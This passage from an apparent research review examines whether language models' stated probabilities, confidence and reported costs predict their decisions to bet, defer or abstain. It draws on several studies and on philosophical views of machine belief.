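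The next table shows how often the model's decision was the best one under different sets of costs. The first column uses costs the model reported when asked about the condition in general. The other columns use costs inferred from decisions it made with either the ordinary prompt or a prompt that added its own earlier probability.

| Model | Reported costs | Inferred costs, ordinary prompt | Inferred costs, own probability in prompt |
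|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The study chose the inferred costs to fit these decisions, which gives them an advantage over the reported costs. Agreement can also be high because a model makes the same choice almost every time. Some models almost always deferred with the ordinary prompt, and a very low cost of deferring fits that behaviour almost perfectly. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's decisions agreed with its inferred costs in 98.6% of the diabetes cases and with its reported costs in none.

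The study concludes that models often can't describe the costs behind their decisions. But the model was asked to help design a clinical decision support system and to say what the relative costs of the errors should be. A model could answer that question reasonably and still decide by other costs, much as a doctor might defer more often than they would recommend to others. The low agreement shows that these reports don't predict what the models do, but it leaves open how well the models would answer a question about their own decisions.

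Inferring costs depends on the stated probabilities being right, so uniform distortions are a serious problem. Suppose a model considers both errors equally bad, so it switches from "no disease" to "disease" at a belief of 50%. If it states half its belief, it switches at a stated 25%, and a missed case appears to matter three times as much as a false alarm. The study checked its results by adding random noise to the stated probabilities and by averaging five statements for each case. With the ordinary prompt, the typical cost ratios changed by no more than about 2.5%. These checks suggest that noise has little effect on the results, but they don't rule out a distortion that affects every answer in the same direction.

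A third check used probabilities from a prompt that described the penalties for errors. For three of the four configurations, these probabilities did worse on the sufficiency test than those from the ordinary prompt. This is a reason to ask for the probability before mentioning any stakes.

### Telling a model what to care about

The study then instructed the models to use particular costs, and inferred their costs again from the new decisions. The cost ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and did so most often for DeepSeek R1. A model's bets can therefore differ from its stated probabilities because it hasn't fully adopted the payoffs in the prompt, even if its belief is the same in both.

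*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* also tested whether beliefs and preferences can be changed separately. The researchers predicted how much each instruction about costs would improve the model's decisions, assuming that it fully adopted the new costs and kept its stated probabilities unchanged. These predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used costs inferred from the new decisions, but some of that increase is expected because those costs already reflect the decisions.

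Giving the models the correct probability had a less predictable effect. If it had changed only their beliefs, the improvement should have been greatest where their stated probabilities had led to the worst decisions, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also allowed the costs to change. The models deferred less when the prompt contained a probability, as if deferring had become more costly. The researchers infer that the probability changed the models' effective preferences.

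The sample answers in the prompts may be a simpler explanation for some of this. Each prompt ended with one to show the format. The sample answer to whether the model could decide was "No" in the ordinary prompt but "Yes" in the prompts that supplied a probability or a set of costs. Models that copied the sample would therefore defer less in the same conditions where the study found less deferral. Repeating the experiment with the same sample answer in every prompt would show how much of the change came from the probability.

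A later study by an overlapping team, *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The models first gave a probability in response to a prompt that didn't mention payoffs. In the main experiment, they then made decisions about the same cases with the payoffs stated. The models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and also changed those probabilities when the prompt mentioned payoffs. Fine-tuning made them much more coherent, even on subjects outside the training data. Each training example combined the model's own earlier probability with the action that followed from it, so fine-tuning taught the models to act on their stated probabilities without making those probabilities more accurate.

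## What a gap between statement and choice says about belief

When a model's stated probabilities and choices disagree, it isn't obvious which, if either, shows what the model believes. Some researchers infer the belief from the choices and dismiss the statement. Others accept the statement and attribute the choices to the model's preferences and to noise. Both may also be noisy evidence of one underlying state, or the model may have no belief at all.

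To compare these views, suppose a model gives a 50% chance that an unnamed company's share price will rise tomorrow. In separate conversations, it refuses a bet that wins one point if the price rises and loses one if it doesn't, and also refuses the opposite bet.

There is no conflict yet. If the model assigns probability $p$ to a rise, the bet on a rise is worth $2p-1$ points on average and the bet against it is worth $1-2p$. One of these is positive unless $p$ is exactly 50%, so an agent that cares only about expected points could refuse both bets only at that probability.

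If each bet instead wins 1.2 points and still loses one, each is worth 0.1 points at 50%, and taking both guarantees a gain of 0.2. To refuse both of these bets as well, a model that cares only about expected points would have to put "rise" and "no rise" each at 45.5% or less, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

### Inferring the belief from the choices

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes a behaviourist view, common in economics, that an agent's credences, or degrees of belief, are just the probabilities that represent its preferences, as in Savage's theorem. The paper also gives a reason to distrust a model's reports about itself. Training teaches models to imitate human language, so a model could write "50%" without being in the state that leads a person to say it.

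Even if we ignore the model's stated probability, its refusals don't settle what it believes about the share price. They fit an agent with a probability of 50%, logarithmic utility and a capital of less than 6 points. They also fit an agent that considers every probability from 40% to 60% and judges each bet by the worst case. More bets could help separate these agents.

Interpretationism, a related view in philosophy, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that models' ability to refer to new things is evidence that they have beliefs, at least for anyone with some confidence in interpretationism.

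An interpretationist wouldn't automatically favour the bets over the stated probability, because writing "50%" is behaviour too. A belief of 50% and a strong dislike of losing points would explain both the statement and all four refusals. If the model instead made hundreds of bets that fit a probability of 30%, the better explanation might be that it believes 30% and reports its beliefs badly.

### Accepting the statement

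Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) recounts an exchange about medical decisions by language models. The speaker infers the models' utility functions from their reported beliefs and their decisions. An audience member objects that models may not have beliefs like people do, and the speaker replies that people's beliefs aren't clear or reliably consistent either.

The speaker's method would take 50% as the model's belief about the share price and attribute the refusals to its preferences. Any risk aversion would explain its refusal at even odds, but refusing to risk one point to win 1.2 takes fairly strong risk aversion. As with the kidney bet, offering the same payoffs on a fair coin, whose chances are known, would help separate risk aversion from a dislike of unknown probabilities.

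The weakness of this approach is that many errors in the stated probabilities can be mistaken for preferences, as would happen with a model that always states half its belief. Keeling and Street add that a stated number is only one of many the model could have produced, so whether it matches any credence is partly chance. Repeating the question reduces this problem, and they recommend doing so at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff on unlikely tokens. Even then, they argue, nobody has explained why the distribution of answers should track a credence.

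### One state behind both answers

Smolin and Wilder's hidden-belief model treats statements and choices as signs of the same estimate. But noise alone can't explain why a language model would consistently refuse both bets in a pair. If its underlying estimate is 50% and it applies the correct threshold at even odds, it should accept each bet about half the time. It would then refuse both bets in about a quarter of paired conversations, and would do so in ten pairs out of ten only about once in a million tries. A prize worth more in one state can't explain these refusals either, because it would make one of the bets more attractive.

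Therefore, either the model needs more than a 50% chance before it bets, or its underlying state includes more than a probability. For example, that state could also represent how little evidence the model has. The stated 50% would then leave out information that affects the bets.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for such a state inside the model. They give four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

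- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as share prices and diseases.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing its output.

The standard of use is the most relevant one when a model's statements and choices disagree. If researchers alter the representation to make a rise seem more likely to the model, it should state a higher probability and be more willing to bet on a rise. If only the stated probability changes, the representation may affect what the model says but not how it bets.

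The other standards help because many things can look like belief on a limited set of questions. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes, small models trained to read beliefs from a language model's activations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They also cite a 2023 study in which the direction that separated activations for true statements from those for false ones differed even between closely related kinds of statement.

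Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that look inside a model are too fragile and that interpretation should be grounded in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Using both kinds of evidence works best for explaining a mismatch between a model's statements and its bets, because a representation that affects neither the statements nor the bets could not explain the mismatch.

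### No belief to find

Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence. They warn that even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them could be unreliable. Probes that perform better than chance show that a model's activations contain information about truth, but a model might carry that information without having credences.

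Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, the model's "50%" doesn't assert anything, and its refusals can't contradict it.

On this view, the model might write "50%" because forecasters often do when they know little, and refuse the bets because its training favours cautious advice. This explains the original answers as well as the other views do, so a better test would be to give the model new evidence. Suppose it reads news that should make a rise 80% likely. If it has a belief about the rise, it should state a higher probability and, in another conversation, accept the 1.2-point bet on a rise while still refusing the opposite bet. If its answers come from two unrelated habits, there is no particular reason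 to expect them to change together.

Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' stated probabilities predict their decisions across many cases, which is hard to explain if the statements and decisions come from unrelated habits. This finding doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the same internal state could guide both the stated probability and the decision without giving the model's words meaning. The dispute doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the model's next decision.

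### Confidence that predicts commitment

Kumaran tested what models' stated confidence tracks, using eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered questions and rated its confidence in each answer, without being told that another decision would follow. It was then shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

Kumaran used concordance, as Smolin and Wilder did, to measure how well the confidence predicted the decision to commit and the correctness of the answer. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Concordance was 0.16 higher for the decision to commit than for correctness, averaged over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. When confidence was calculated from the token probabilities of the answer options, the average difference was close to zero.

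A model that acts on its stated probabilities could produce the same result if those probabilities are poor estimates. Suppose it states 80% for 50 answers and commits to all of them, and states 40% for another 50 and withholds them all. If 30 of the first group and 25 of the second are right, its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly but has a concordance of only 0.55 with correctness.

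Kumaran tried to rule out the possibility that stated confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. For the non-reasoning models, the analysis removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median concordance 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate readiness to commit.

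The conclusion doesn't follow if the model bases its decision on the same faulty estimate. Removing the accurate part of that estimate leaves its errors. These would still affect the decision but wouldn't predict the right answer, so false beliefs would produce the same pattern as a separate readiness to commit.

Kumaran also used a probe to read Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the model had answered, before it was told it could abstain. The probe predicted, with a concordance of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain, while another probe predicted whether the answer was correct at only 0.66. Kumaran then steered the model along a direction associated with stated confidence, after removing the part shared with token confidence. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. This is evidence that stated confidence is tied to the model's choices, at least in Gemma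 4 31B.

Stated confidence is thus a useful guide to which answers a model will stand by, but a weaker guide to which are true. In the non-reasoning models, token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with a concordance of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. In the reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons.

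### Changing confidence from inside

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether changing a model's internal confidence would change its decisions. They used multiple-choice questions with four answers and measured confidence mainly by token probabilities. When abstaining was added as a fifth option, GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. The model was about equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was 77%.

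For the causal test, the researchers compared Gemma 3 27B's activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 where it favoured one only slightly. They then added or subtracted this difference in the model's activations on 500 other questions. The abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

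The experiment shows that this direction affects abstention, but not that it represents belief in the answer. The researchers chose the questions partly by how likely the model was to abstain, so the direction could also encode a preference for abstaining. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to shifts in confidence from abstaining to the answers. But the model always chose its most likely option, so those shifts almost determined whether it abstained.

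Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. In Gemma, a probe of activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures imperfectly reflect a richer internal state. That fits the view that statements and choices have a common source, though the probe could also be detecting two separate signals in the same activations.

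In the last part of the study, the researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained far too readily, doing so about half the time when its measured confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%. Predicting a model's action from its confidence therefore requires knowing the threshold it actually uses, which can be very different from the one in its instructions.

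Confidence can also change without any gain in knowledge. When steering moved Gemma from the lowest confidence to the highest, the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Neither higher confidence nor greater willingness to act is by itself evidence that an answer is true.

### Choices with nothing at stake

None of these models gained or lost anything by abstaining. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this a basic problem with using bets to measure belief. A model can't receive its winnings, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. They therefore think the standard methods based on bets and scoring rules don't work for models.

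The objection could also explain why the model refused the bets on the share price. If points are worth nothing to the model, it has no reason to accept either bet, whatever it believes. The experimenter could test this by raising the prize to ten points while keeping the loss at one. If the model then accepts both bets, it is responding to the described payoffs. If it still refuses, it may not value points, or it may refuse to gamble at all.

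One reply is that a test can predict a model's behaviour without real payment if the model responds to described payoffs in a regular way and responds similarly in the situation one wants to predict. A medical agent isn't paid when its patient recovers, so paying it during a test wouldn't necessarily make the test more realistic.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, provide evidence that unpaid choices can be regular. They gave four models, each with and without reasoning, choices between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on all of them. From 400 problems per subject, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

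$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f,$$

where $d_f$ is the difference between the options' ratings on attribute $f$ and $\beta_f$ is its weight. Suppose drug A is one level better on efficacy, with a weight of 1.4, and one level worse on safety, with a weight of 0.9. If the drugs are otherwise equal and $\beta_0$ is zero, the log-odds are 0.5, and the model should choose A about 62% of the time. On 100 new problems per subject, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices.

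The models were less reliable at explaining their choices. The attribute they named as most important matched the one with the greatest influence in the formula 61.0% of the time. If they always named an attribute that favoured their choice, they could have matched at most about 80% of the time, because the formula sometimes predicted the other option. Choosing at random among the attributes that favoured their choice would have matched about half the time if the ratings were drawn evenly, so the models' explanations were only modestly better than guessing.

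The formula's answer also better predicted what would change a choice. In 314 cases where the formula and the model identified different attributes, removing the formula's attribute from the prompt changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's. Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", meaning that the models act as if they had stable priorities but can only partly report them.

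The study tested stated reasons, so it doesn't show that stated probabilities predict action equally poorly. It does suggest checking a model's statements against its past choices before using those statements to predict its next choice. The problems had no correct answers, so the study provides no evidence about whether a stated probability helps in judging what is true.

Regular choices only partly answer the objection about payment. They can help predict similar choices, but we can infer a probability from a bet only if the model treats the described prize as worth having. A model might also behave differently when its decisions have consequences. To test this, an experimenter could offer a trading agent the same share-price bets twice, first as described gambles and then as orders placed with real money. If the agent refuses the gambles but places the orders, its refusals are a poor guide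 to how it will trade.
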